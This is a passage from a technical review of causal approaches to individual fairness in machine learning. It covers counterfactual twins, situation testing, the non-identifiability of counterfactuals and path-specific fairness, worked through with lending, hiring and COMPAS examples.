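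The two studies also found very different levels of unfairness after ordinary training on Adult. The unfair area was 21 per cent for the neural network in the CAPIFY study and 5 per cent for the logistic regression here, with almost the same accuracy. CAPIFY reduced the neural network's unfair area only to 7 per cent. The studies may have fitted their causal equations differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that choosing a simpler classifier can reduce unfairness as much as adding a fairness penalty.

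Training can also use a causal model without any twins. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) measure how much a rejected mortgage applicant would have to change to be approved, allowing one change to cause others. In the model of education and income, an applicant who needs 3 more points on E + I could gain them with one extra unit of education, since that would also raise income by 2. Rejected women in their data needed more effort than rejected men, even when standard group criteria held. Penalising this difference during training reduced it by more than 90 per cent when the penalty used the causal model, and by more than 50 per cent when it treated features as independent. But the causal penalty also reduced accuracy more and raised expected credit losses. Both penalties compare group averages, so they do not protect any particular applicant.

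### Scoring fairness with the training model

Ehyaei and colleagues calculate the unfair area with the same causal metric they use in training. This is reasonable for artificial data, because they wrote the equations themselves. For Adult and COMPAS, they took a causal graph from earlier research and fitted equations to it. A small unfair area on those datasets shows that training achieved its mathematical goal, but it is evidence of less discrimination only if the fitted model is right.

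Suppose the bank assumes that being male directly adds 1 to income, when it really adds 2. The bank subtracts 4 points from men's scores to remove the effect of gender, but the true effect is 5, so men keep an unearned advantage of one point. An auditor who uses the bank's model will construct the wrong twins, find that they all get the same scores as the real applicants, and report an unfair area of zero at Δ = 0.

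The equations for Adult contain a debatable assumption of this kind. They allow sex to affect education and weekly working hours, but they assume that no other variable, including sex, affects marital status. A person and their twin therefore always have the same marital status. If sex does influence who is married at the time of a census, a classifier could pass that influence on to its predictions without increasing the measured unfair area.

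### Situation testing

An auditor who cannot retrain a classifier can still examine its decisions. Situation testing began as a legal technique for proving discrimination, in which investigators compare the treatment of people who are alike except for a protected attribute. In 2011 Thanh and colleagues turned it into an algorithm for searching past decisions. For a woman who complains that a bank rejected her because of her sex, it works as follows:

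1. Find the k women whose records are most similar to hers. These form the control group.
2. Find the k men whose records are most similar to hers. These form the test group.
3. Subtract the test group's rejection rate from the control group's. A positive difference is a sign of possible discrimination.

The similarity metric averages scaled differences, like the earlier hiring formula, and counts a categorical difference as 0 or 1. To allow for chance, an auditor can calculate a lower confidence limit,

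p_c − p_t − 1.645 √([p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / k),

where p_c and p_t are the rejection rates in the control and test groups. If the bank rejected 9 of 15 similar women and 2 of 15 similar men, the difference is 47 percentage points and the lower limit is 21. Since the limit is above zero, the difference is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

A plain average gives every feature the same importance, even one that has little influence on the bank's decision. In 2016, Zhang, Wu and Wu proposed weighting each feature by its causal effect on the decision. If income affects who gets a loan more than length of residence does, a difference in income then counts for more. The method uses causal knowledge only to decide which people are close to the complainant. It still compares her with men whose records are roughly the same as hers.

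### Starting from the twin

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, change the second step by looking for men similar to the woman's counterfactual twin. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of $35,000 and an account balance of $7,048. According to the causal model, being a woman lowered both, and as a man she would have had a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852.

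| Group | Who belongs to it | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Women with records close to | 35,000 and 7,048 | 35,000 and 7,048 |
| Test | Men with records close to | 35,000 and 7,048 | 50,796 and 13,852 |

The control and test groups together resemble a neighbourhood under a causal fair metric, with one cluster around the woman and another around her twin. But Alvarez and Ruggieri measure distance on the recorded features, so in a nonlinear model the two clusters may cover different ranges of background variables.

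The method was tested on 5,000 artificial loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds 225,000, regardless of sex. The woman in the example scores 70,240 and her twin 120,056, so this bank would reject both, along with most people like either of them. The method can only help women much closer to the cutoff.

The other dataset came from the law school survey that Kusner and colleagues used. Alvarez and Ruggieri invented an admission rule that accepts 2.3 per cent of applicants based on grades and LSAT scores. They treated any positive difference in rejection rates as a case of possible discrimination.

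| Cases found | k = 15 | k = 30 | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, sex: ordinary | 55 | 65 | 84 | 107 | 204 |
| Loans, sex: counterfactual | 288 | 313 | 342 | 395 | 534 |
| Law school, race: ordinary | 33 | 51 | 61 | 64 | 78 |
| Law school, race: counterfactual | 256 | 309 | 337 | 400 | 503 |
| Law school, sex: ordinary | 77 | 101 | 229 | 258 | 484 |
| Law school, sex: counterfactual | 78 | 120 | 253 | 296 | 493 |

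The loan cases that only the counterfactual method found show why the counts differ. With k = 15, the bank rejected on average 92 per cent of the women in the control groups and 99 per cent of the men with similar records, so ordinary situation testing detected no disadvantage. But the bank rejected only 5 per cent of the men who resembled the women's counterfactual twins.

For sex in the law school data, the two methods find almost the same number of cases. At k = 15, ordinary situation testing finds more statistically significant cases, 57 against 43. A likely reason is that sex has only a weak link to grades and test scores in this survey, as Kusner and colleagues found. If changing a woman's sex barely changes her record, both methods search for men with nearly the same grades and scores.

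A higher count does not mean a method is more accurate, because there is no independent list of real victims to check it against. The loan data contain a deliberate penalty on women's salaries and balances, so a method that corrects for the penalty is bound to find its effects. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that testing in a setting already known to be biased can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy. They call their findings *prima facie* evidence, which a bank could still answer by showing that it needs to consider salary and balance.

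The counts also rise with k, partly because larger groups include people who are less like the complainant. If k were large enough to include everyone, the difference would be the gap in rejection rates between men and women, and the test would be for statistical parity. At k = 250, the control group already contains about 15 per cent of the women in the loan data.

### When twins get the same decision

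Counterfactual fairness compares a woman only with her twin. In the loan data, 376 women were rejected by a bank that would have approved their twins. Alvarez and Ruggieri also ran a version of their test that adds the woman to the control group and her twin to the test group. With k = 15, it found all 376 women and 44 more. Those 44 received the same decision as their twins, but decisions differed between the people around them and the people around their twins.

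Comparing one woman with her twin can miss discrimination near the cutoff. A woman just above the cutoff may get her loan, as her twin would, while many women almost identical to her fall just below it. Her twin is safely above the cutoff, and so are the men who resemble him. In one such case, the bank rejected 8 of the 16 women similar to her (the control group) and none of the 16 men similar to her twin (the test group).

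The result is better evidence that the bank disadvantages women like her than that it discriminated against her in particular. The test covers every woman in the data, including those who got a loan, and the people in both groups for these additional cases score above the cutoff on average.

The finding also doesn't show that a classifier can be counterfactually fair to everybody and still discriminate in this way, because the bank treated 376 women differently from their twins. In a linear additive model such as the one for education and income, women near the complainant and men near her twin have similar background values. A classifier that used only those values would reject the two groups at similar rates, apart from chance and differences in how densely the two sexes are spread. Alvarez and Ruggieri's proof that the two tests can disagree concerns a single woman and her twin, with a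 decision boundary drawn so that their neighbours get different results.

### Race and sex together

Alvarez and Ruggieri distinguish multiple discrimination, in which a non-white woman is disadvantaged both as a woman and as a non-white person, from intersectional discrimination, in which she is disadvantaged as a non-white woman. To test for multiple discrimination, they create one twin by changing her sex and another by changing her race, run a separate test with each, and require a positive result in both. To test for intersectional discrimination, they combine race and sex into one attribute and run a single test against everyone who is not a non-white woman.

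Among roughly 1,830 non-white women in the law school data, the counterfactual method found 8 cases of multiple discrimination and 130 of intersectional discrimination at k = 15. In the cases that only the intersectional test found, average rejection rates were:

| Attribute changed | Control group | Test group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 96% | 94% |
| Race | 93% | 23% |
| Both, as one attribute | 93% | 1% |

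Changing only these women's sex makes almost no difference, so requiring positive results for both sex and race excludes many of them, despite the very large gap for race. This matters because, according to Alvarez and Ruggieri, European Union law recognizes multiple but not intersectional discrimination. The size of the difference depends partly on the admission rule they invented for the experiment.

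### Changing only the name

In the simplest audit, the auditor creates the cases to compare. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs, giving some a typically white name and others a typically Black name. To test a language model that screens job applications, an auditor can likewise submit the same application twice, changing only the name or the stated gender. The auditor needs no causal model and can repeat the test as often as necessary.

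Alvarez and Ruggieri group the 2004 experiment with ordinary situation testing because both change the protected attribute and keep everything else the same. In the model of gender, education and income, swapping the man's name produces the woman with the same record, whereas his counterfactual twin would have to submit a different CV.

The same feature can therefore make a classifier pass one kind of audit and fail the other. The score E + I ignores gender, so it passes every name-swap test, but it favours the man over his twin. The corrected score E + I − 4G treats twins alike, but an auditor who changed the name on the man's application to a woman's would see the score rise, and could report that the bank discriminates against men.

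## The causal knowledge the metric requires

Every counterfactual twin described so far came from structural equations that somebody wrote down or assumed. A lender has only its applicants' records. It can fit equations to those records and might run experiments, but very different equations can fit the same data and give the same person different twins.

### Two models that fit the same data

Ehyaei and colleagues demonstrate this with an example adapted from a textbook. V₁ is the protected attribute, and the first two equations are

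V₁ = U₁

V₂ = V₁ × (1 − U₂).

U₁ and U₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let U₃ be a whole number from 0 to N, with every value equally likely. The third variable, V₃, follows different rules in the two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| V₁ and V₂ differ, and U₃ = 0 | V₃ = V₂ | V₃ = V₂ |
| V₁ and V₂ differ, and U₃ > 0 | V₃ = V₁ | V₃ = V₁ |
| V₁ and V₂ are equal | V₃ = U₃ | V₃ = N − U₃ |

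If N is 9, one person in 40 has the record (1, 0, 0). For such a person, V₂ is 0 although V₁ is 1, so U₂ must be 1. V₁ and V₂ differ and V₃ matches V₂, so U₃ must be 0. If V₁ is changed to 0 and the background values stay the same, V₂ is still 0. V₁ and V₂ are then equal, so the last row applies. The twin is (0, 0, 0) in model A and (0, 0, N) in model B.

No data could show which twin is right. U₃ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to N, so N − U₃ is too. V₃ therefore has the same distribution in both models for every combination of V₁ and V₂ values, whether people have those values naturally or an experimenter assigned them. Both models also have the same causal graph, which shows which variables affect which.

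If the protected attribute affects any other feature, estimating a causal fair metric requires knowledge from outside the data. Ehyaei and colleagues conclude that this knowledge must be the true structural equations. More data would not help, and neither would knowing the graph. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because knowing the general form of the equations can be enough, and some changes to the equations leave every twin the same.

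The problem arises even with two yes-or-no variables. Suppose 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women have a degree, and nothing affects both sex and education. There are four kinds of people: those who would have a degree whatever their sex, those who would never have one, those who would have one only as a man, and those who would have one only as a woman. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) points out that, in a model of this kind, the shares of the four types involve three unknown numbers, and the data determine only two. The proportion of people whose degree status depends on their sex could therefore be anything from 20 to 100 per cent. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) calls this proportion the counterfactual influence of one variable on the other.

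### How additive noise picks out a twin

The model of gender, education and income gave each person a single twin because it is an additive noise model. With enough data, a lender could estimate the average income for each combination of gender and education. The man with an education of 1 and an income of 1 earns 2 less than the average for men with his education, so his U_I is −2. The lender then assumes that his twin also earns 2 less than the average for women with her education, which makes her income −2.

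The data don't support that last step. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, points out that additive noise amounts to assuming that people keep their rank. This man is at about the 2nd percentile of income among men with his education, so the assumption puts his twin at the same percentile among women with hers. De Lara also describes a model with the opposite assumption, in which the noise changes sign. Here, that model would leave the income equation unchanged for men and make it I = 2E − U_I for women. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, every average, spread and experimental result would stay the same, but the twin would be at the 98th percentile, with an income of 2.

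The change reverses which of the bank's two scores treats the man and his twin equally. Under the original model, E + I put the man 4 points above his twin, and the corrected score E + I − 4G was the same for both. With the sign reversed, E + I gives both of them 2, and the corrected score puts the man 4 points below his twin.

A partial reversal is more plausible than a complete one, since employers might reward assertiveness in men and penalize it in women. If the correlation between a person's two possible values of the income noise were 0.6, the twin's income would average −1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Silva's example of exam scores involves the same unknown correlation. De Lara calls the choice arbitrary and unfalsifiable, and proposes making it openly. An analyst would first fit the part of the model that experiments can test, then state separately how a person's outcomes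 in different circumstances are related.

The lender's calculation also requires that there be no hidden common causes. In the earlier example of company B, a hidden age factor added a point to the test results of one sex. An analyst who ruled out hidden causes would attribute that point to sex itself and give every candidate a twin whose test result was wrong by one point.

The additive noise assumption is partly testable. It would be wrong if women's incomes were more spread out than men's at the same level of education. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge in the Wasserstein paper that additive noise may not capture every real causal relationship, and mention two broader families of models that also identify counterfactuals, one of which allows the spread to vary. But these families still preserve people's ranks, which no test can check. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural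 Causal Models* (2023) shows that counterfactuals are again not identifiable if a variable's background consists of several numbers instead of one. It gives a general method for constructing models that fit the observed data equally well but have different counterfactuals.

A lender that assumes additive noise still has to estimate the equations from a limited sample. Ehyaei and colleagues bounded the effect of this estimation error on causally fair robust optimization. Suppose that, with N people in the sample, the estimated distance between any two people is wrong by at most a constant times N^−η. Then the classifier's worst-case average loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by an amount that shrinks like N^−½ or N^−η, whichever is slower. If η is ¼, halving the excess eventually takes 16 times as much data. The theorem assumes that the true model has additive noise and that the estimated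 metric converges to the true one. If people do not keep their ranks, the first assumption fails, and a larger sample makes the lender's estimate more precise without correcting the metric.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

Another option is to calculate every answer consistent with the data, like the range of 20 to 100 per cent in the degree example. Statisticians call this partial identification. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies it to the direct, indirect and spurious effects of a protected attribute, without assuming additive noise.

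Their method begins with an algorithm that searches for causal graphs compatible with the data, including graphs with hidden common causes. The researchers discard any graph that contradicts background knowledge, such as one in which a criminal record affects a person's age. They then sample thousands of causal models that fit the data, calculate the effect in each, and report the range that contains 95 per cent of the results. Sampling is feasible because each recorded feature takes only a few values. For example, with four yes-or-no features, background variables with 17 possible values are enough to represent any model.

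Rho and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS and measured effects on the probability of a risk score above 5 out of 10. For race, they found a spurious effect of 23 to 28 percentage points, to the disadvantage of African-American defendants. The direct and indirect effects were exactly zero, because the graph they arrived at has no causal path from race to the score. By this analysis, COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race.

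The results for age and sex were less clear. The direct effect of being over 30 instead of under 30 lay between −0.235 and 0.001. Rho and colleagues call this effect negative, although the range just includes zero. When they estimated the direct effect without restricting it to one age group, the range was −0.004 to 0.098, which is mostly positive. The ranges for sex were too wide to support a conclusion.

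The ranges also leave out some uncertainty. They cover 95 per cent of the sampled models, so a true effect could lie outside them, and they depend on the chosen graph being correct. Rho and colleagues warn that a different search algorithm could produce a different graph, and that their results for race apply only to a comparison of Black defendants with all other defendants.

### Several candidate models

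Researchers can use several causal models if they don't trust any single one. In 2017 Russell and colleagues proposed training a predictor to give a person and their twins similar predictions under every model on a list. Duong, Li and Xu (2023), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, consider this promising but object that someone still has to supply the list.

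Hedging in this way can also be too restrictive. If a lender takes both the original income equation and the sign-reversed one seriously, the man has two possible twins, women with an education of 0 and incomes of −2 and 2. If a metric puts him at distance zero from both women, the triangle inequality requires it to put them at distance zero from each other. Applying such a metric to everyone would prevent the lender from distinguishing unusually high earners from unusually low ones. Russell's method avoids this extreme by requiring only approximately equal predictions.

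*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) generates the list of graphs automatically for auditing. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, too many to consider by hand, so the method repeatedly resamples the data, searches each sample for plausible graphs, fits a model to each graph, and calculates each person's twin under each model. An auditor can restrict the search, for example by ruling out any graph in which income affects race.

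They tried this on artificial data with a protected attribute and two features, X₁ and X₂. The table shows the results for one logistic regression classifier, where a positive prediction counts as an acceptance.

| Restriction on the graphs | Rejected people whose twins would be accepted | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60% |
| Neither feature affects the attribute | 57.9% | 50 to 67% |
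| The attribute does not directly affect X₁ | 0.4% | 0 to 7% |
| The attribute does not directly affect X₂ | 18.4% | 0 to 59% |

Every row uses the same classifier and data. An auditor who made the second assumption would report severe discrimination, one who made the third would report almost none, and both would be fairly confident.

Valério and colleagues also trained classifiers on the COMPAS records, leaving out race. They assumed that race, age and sex can affect the other features but not the reverse. Among the white defendants who one classifier predicted would not reoffend, 28.8 per cent would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been Black (95 per cent range 28.8 to 28.8).

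This is hard to reconcile with Rho and colleagues' finding that race has no causal effect on COMPAS scores. The two studies examined different predictions, but they also made different assumptions about hidden causes. Valério and colleagues assume that there are none, so once they have ruled out an effect of criminal records on race, they have to treat any association between the two as an effect of race. Rho and colleagues allow hidden common causes, such as the neighbourhood where someone lives, and attribute the association to those. The very narrow range that Valério and colleagues report reflects only uncertainty about the graph, not the possibility of hidden causes. In 2019, Kilbertus and colleagues instead kept the graph fixed and varied the strength of hidden causes.

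### Methods that need no full graph

Duong and colleagues try to avoid specifying the causal model. They train one network to summarize a person's features and two others to predict the outcome from the summary. Only one predictor also receives the protected attribute. They train the summarizing network to make the predictions accurate while removing any advantage from having the attribute as an input.

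This training objective does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Suppose loan repayment depends only on education and income. Gender then adds no predictive information beyond those two, so a summary that repeats education and income meets the objective perfectly. The man and his twin would still get different predictions.

Other methods learn what to remove from a dataset. *CausalPre* (2025) adjusts a dataset before training, using relationships it extracts from the data instead of a causal graph. *FairPFN* (2025) trains a neural network on many artificial datasets with known causal models to remove the effects of a protected attribute from a real dataset. The artificial datasets all have a yes-or-no protected attribute with no causes of its own, so the network has been trained only on that kind of case.

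The original income equation and the sign-reversed one produce the same data, so a method that uses only the data must produce the same classifier whichever equation is true. The twins differ between the two cases, so the classifier can be counterfactually fair in both only if it discards most of the information in people's incomes. Zuo and colleagues (2022) accept a similar loss of information. They use whatever is known about the graph to find features that the protected attribute cannot affect, and predict from those alone. This is safe if the partial graph is right, but it may leave few features to use.

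Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, use a declared policy to settle some of the causal questions. They consider organizations that hold different facts about the same people, such as a bank with account histories and an employer with income records. For each feature, their method tests whether a blurred summary of the protected attribute helps to predict that feature from the others. It uses the results to propose which features the attribute does not affect, which it may legitimately affect, and which are forbidden proxies. It creates a person's counterfactual record by changing only the legitimately affected features.

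The researchers say that the goal is "not causal identification", and that people should make the final assignment under the policy. In their experiments, the method labelled the top 60 per cent of features as affected by the attribute, and the top half of those as proxies, regardless of the dataset. On a German credit dataset, editing the records changed 0.09 per cent of decisions, compared with 0.68 per cent for the best competing method, and accuracy was about one percentage point lower. This is good evidence that the decisions are stable under those edits, but the edited records may not be the people's real counterfactuals.

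*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) avoids causal graphs by matching people with their nearest neighbours on merit. Somebody must then decide what counts as merit and how to measure closeness, which is the original problem of choosing a similarity metric.

### Learning the metric from labelled pairs

ECAPIFY, the last method in the paper with the two-model example, obtains the missing information from labels. It is a version of CAPIFY for cases where nobody knows the structural equations. A neural network turns each person's record into a short list of numbers, which should play the role of the background variables left after dropping the protected attribute. The distance between two people's lists is then the estimated causal metric. Ehyaei and colleagues trained such networks with three kinds of label:

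- the exact causal distance between two people;
- whether two people are near or far, meaning within a chosen radius of each other or not;
- which of two people is closer to a third.

With near and far labels, for example, training pulls the lists of near pairs together and pushes those of far pairs apart until they reach a minimum separation. ECAPIFY then uses the trained metric to estimate each person's twins, and trains a classifier with a penalty based on the twin with the worst combined loss, slope and curvature.

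The next table shows how often the learned metric correctly judged whether two people from the Adult census data were within the radius.

| Labels | Accuracy at radius 0.1 | Accuracy at radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distances | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Near or far | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| Which of two is closer | 0.619 | 0.805 |

Ilvento expected people to find the third kind of label easier than numbers, but it was not much use at the smaller radius, since guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5 if near and far pairs were equally common. Exact distances worked best, though few people could supply them.

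Classifiers trained with ECAPIFY had about as little unfair area as those trained with CAPIFY, which was given the causal model, and did better than those trained by ordinary or adversarial methods. However, Ehyaei and colleagues used an assumed causal model to generate the 10,000 labelled examples for each dataset, so no human judged any of the pairs. For Adult, the model included only sex, age and years of education. The experiment shows that a network can recover a simple causal metric from many correct labels, but not that people can provide such labels. Ehyaei and colleagues regret the lack of real datasets for testing this.

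The labels would be difficult to provide. In the model of gender, education and income, a judge would have to label the man with E = 1 and I = 1 as similar to a woman with E = 0 and I = −2, and as dissimilar to the woman whose record is identical to his. To do this reliably, the judge would need to know that being male raises education by 1 and income by 3, and to believe that people keep their rank. The labels could then supply what the data cannot, but only if the judge's causal beliefs are right. Shah's annotators often disagreed about which defendants were similar, even though they could judge from the records alone. A panel judging causal similarity would also have to agree about the effects of sex or race, and Fleisher's worry about shared prejudice would extend to the panel's beliefs about these effects.

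## Which effects of a protected attribute should count as unfair

Even a panel that knew exactly how gender affects education and income would have to decide which of those effects a lender should disregard. A causal fair metric disregards them all, including effects on qualifications that a job may require, because it puts a person at distance zero from their counterfactual twin. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, observe that a physical fitness test may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting. If sex affects the results, a construction firm using a causal fair metric has to treat a man who passes the same as his female twin who fails, even if she could not do the work.

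Cancelling every effect can also hide discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company where women perform one unit better than men on average, and a biased executive adds one unit to men's salaries. The two effects cancel, so every employee would earn the same salary if their sex were different. If the metric measures differences in the background variable for performance, expected salaries also satisfy the Lipschitz condition. The company still pays women less than men who perform equally well.

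### Fair and unfair paths

Path-specific fairness treats such effects separately. A path is a chain of arrows in the causal graph, such as the one from gender through education to income. Somebody decides which paths are fair. The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) repeats figures showing that the university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones. The gap arose because women applied more often to more selective departments, and it vanished within departments. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states the common view that an effect of gender through choice of department is not unfair.

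Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call department choice a resolving variable, a variable that gender influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. They describe two attitudes to the remaining features. A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute to the decision unless a resolving variable blocks it. A benevolent observer accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, such as a person's name. The two disagree about features that nobody has classified. If applicants' career plans are one of these, the sceptic forbids an effect of gender through them and the benevolent observer allows it.

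Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along disallowed paths. They set limits on its size, look for the population closest to the real one in which the effect stays within those limits, and make predictions for that population. The limits apply to an average, so large effects on individuals can still cancel out. Chiappa's criterion, from *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), applies to each individual. Under it, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute differed only along the unfair paths. If every path is unfair, this is ordinary counterfactual fairness, as *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) points out.

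In the model of gender, education and income, the man with E = 1 and I = 1 has a different female counterpart for each choice of unfair paths. The last column shows the score E + I corrected so that he and his counterpart get the same result.

| Effects of gender that count as unfair | His counterpart | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | E = 1, I = 1 | E + I |
| The direct effect on income | E = 1, I = 0 | E + I − G |
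| Effects through education | E = 0, I = −1 | E + I − 3G |
| All | E = 0, I = −2 | E + I − 4G |

A similarity metric can follow any of these choices. If only the direct effect on income is unfair, the designer can leave education as recorded and use |E − E′| + |U_I − U_I′|. The man is then at distance 0 from a woman with E = 1 and I = 0, but at distance 1 from his full counterfactual twin, so this is no longer a causal fair metric. It also no longer guarantees statistical parity, because men have one more unit of education on average, which raises the earthmover distance between men and women from 0 to 1.

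Data alone cannot determine which row of the table to choose. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) leaves the choice to ethical standards and context. Even after that choice, data alone cannot show whether a predictor complies with it. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no test based only on the joint distribution of the data can generally detect an effect that bypasses the resolving variables, even when those variables are specified.

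### Business necessity

Business necessity, the defence that a job requires a particular feature, amounts to declaring the causal path through that feature fair. Plečko and Bareinboim showed that a regulator rules out this defence by requiring both an earthmover distance of zero between men and women and the Lipschitz condition under a metric that counts every feature except sex.

Dwork and colleagues do not require a zero transport cost, so this difficulty affects only a regulator who wants the condition to guarantee parity. A causal fair metric creates the same difficulty even when no one demands parity. In the model of gender, education and income, men have more education, but the transport cost between men and women is zero because the metric ignores the difference that gender causes. An employer who needs educated staff gets no exemption unless the designer writes one into the metric.

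Plečko and Bareinboim propose an algorithm, Causal Individual Fairness, that allows exemptions. It changes the records of one group, one kind of variable at a time, using the cheapest transport at each step:

1. Confounders, such as age. Move the group's distribution onto the other group's. If the confounders are exempt, leave them alone.
2. Mediators, such as a test score. Move them onto the other group's distribution among people with the corresponding confounders. If the mediators are exempt, keep the group's own distribution, but update it for any change made in step 1.
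3. The outcome. Move it onto the other group's distribution among people with the corresponding confounders and mediators. This step has no exemption.

Under the standard fairness model, the direct effect of the attribute on the new outcome is always zero. The indirect effect is zero unless the mediators are exempt, and the spurious effect is zero unless the confounders are.

The example of the firm hiring accountants shows how much an exemption can change. Women there gain a point on the test and lose a point by being younger, so the two effects cancel. The results below assume that the algorithm moves women onto men, whose offer rate stays at 72 per cent.

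| Exempt as necessary for the job | Women who get an offer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| Age only | 50% |
| Test score only | 87% |
| Both | 72% |

If only the test is exempt, the algorithm makes each woman one unit older, which adds a point to her score, and she keeps her one-point advantage over men of the same age. If only age is exempt, her age stays the same and she loses that advantage. These figures depend on the structural equations, because no woman in this invented population is as old as any man, so we could not learn from data alone how an older woman would score.

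Moving whole records at once can leave an indirect effect in place, though it would be simpler than moving one variable at a time. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, men with the higher of two test scores always get a job offer, and men with the lower score get one half the time. For women it is the reverse. Both groups have the same distribution of scores, and 75 per cent of each get an offer. Because the two scores are very close together, the smallest change that makes women's records match men's involves relabelling rejected high-scoring women as low scorers. The records then match exactly, but an indirect effect of 12.5 percentage points remains. Moving one variable at a time changes only the outcomes, not the scores, and removes both effects.

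Real disputes may require exempting some confounders or mediators but not others. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a lawsuit over the COMPAS risk scores in which a judge allows the use of age, prior offences and the degree of the charge, but not gender or juvenile offences. Age and gender are both confounders here, and prior and juvenile offences are both mediators. The algorithm can only exempt all the confounders together or all the mediators together, so it could not implement the ruling.

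In 2018 census data on US government employees, men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. Plečko and Bareinboim attribute roughly $10,000 to a direct effect of sex and $5,100 to effects through family status, education and work, with a small offset from age, race and nationality. Whether the $5,100 counts as discrimination depends on which of those features an employer may base pay on. The $10,000 is the part the recorded features don't explain, so it would include the effect of any unrecorded difference between men's and women's jobs.

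### Whether sex can change on its own

All these methods assume that changing a person's sex in a causal model is meaningful. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Causal diagrams assume modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, and that one could alter it while the others stayed as they are.
2. An arrow from sex to department choice therefore implies that sex would still be what it is if men and women chose departments in the same way.
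3. But sex is a social status as well as a set of bodily features, and patterns such as men's greater tendency to apply to mathematics departments are part of what that status consists in.
4. Altering such a pattern therefore changes what sex means, and may change how it affects everything else.
5. So there is no effect of sex on its own, apart from these patterns, for a model to measure.

They use religion to explain the difference between a part and an effect. Belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what Catholicism is, not a result of being Catholic in the way that a broken window is the result of a thrown rock. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays, nobody would describe this as the same religion with one of its effects removed.

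To support the third premise, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be wrong in the way that sex discrimination is. It would be wrong in that way if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them differently in many other ways. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that these practices make up the category that discrimination law protects.

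The example shows only that social practices help to explain why sex discrimination is especially wrong. But a practice can make a trait morally important without being part of the trait, just as a history of persecution can make a surname dangerous to carry. So someone can accept that explanation of the wrong and still treat department choice as an effect of sex.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar objection by asking what race is. If races do not exist, as racial sceptics hold, there is no attribute to change. If race is a social construction, it consists partly in relations of power, which a binary variable leaves out. They think counterfactual fairness may therefore have to treat race as a biological attribute, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. They also argue that counterfactuals require a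 judgement about which imaginary worlds are most similar to ours, and that people with different standpoints will judge this differently.

Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same. Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that this overlooks how structural counterfactuals work. If the causal model is right, changing the protected attribute also changes every feature it affects. The man's counterfactual female twin has less education and a lower income than he does, so the model accounts for gender's effects on both.

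This corrects a misreading, but it does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to modularity. The twin's education comes from the equation E = G + U_E, and the calculation assumes that this equation and the man's U_E stay the same when his gender changes. Path-specific fairness assumes even more, because the counterpart with E = 1 and I = 0 is male in the education equation and female in the income equation. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a designer who exempts education to make the metric less strict than to one who cancels every effect.

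A better reply is that a lender's question concerns one applicant, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mostly discuss changes to whole categories, such as a world in which mathematics is no longer a male subject. They accept that individuals can depart from a pattern, as a Catholic who never attends Mass does, but insist that causal diagrams represent claims about categories in general. A counterfactual twin lives in the present society, with its ideas about men and women, so the category doesn't have to change. It is still hard to say what it means for the man and a woman with a different upbringing to have the same talent for education.

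Kilbertus and colleagues intervene not on sex or race itself but on proxies, such as a name or the language a family speaks at home, which an experimenter can often change. Suppose a test result is X = αA + βP + N, where A is the protected attribute, P the proxy and N everything else. The score X − βP equals αA + N, so intervening on the proxy does not change it, but it still includes any effect of the attribute that bypasses the proxy. Kusner and colleagues similarly suggested intervening on perceived race, but Kasirzadeh and Smart object that there is no agreed perception of race to intervene on.

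A designer could also give up the claim about what would have happened, and present the metric as a policy that a woman with a certain record should count as this man's equal. The social-construction objection does not apply to a policy. But the causal model no longer provides independent evidence of who is similar, and the designer has to defend the policy on moral grounds, as Dwork and colleagues expected.

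### All else equal or all else adjusted

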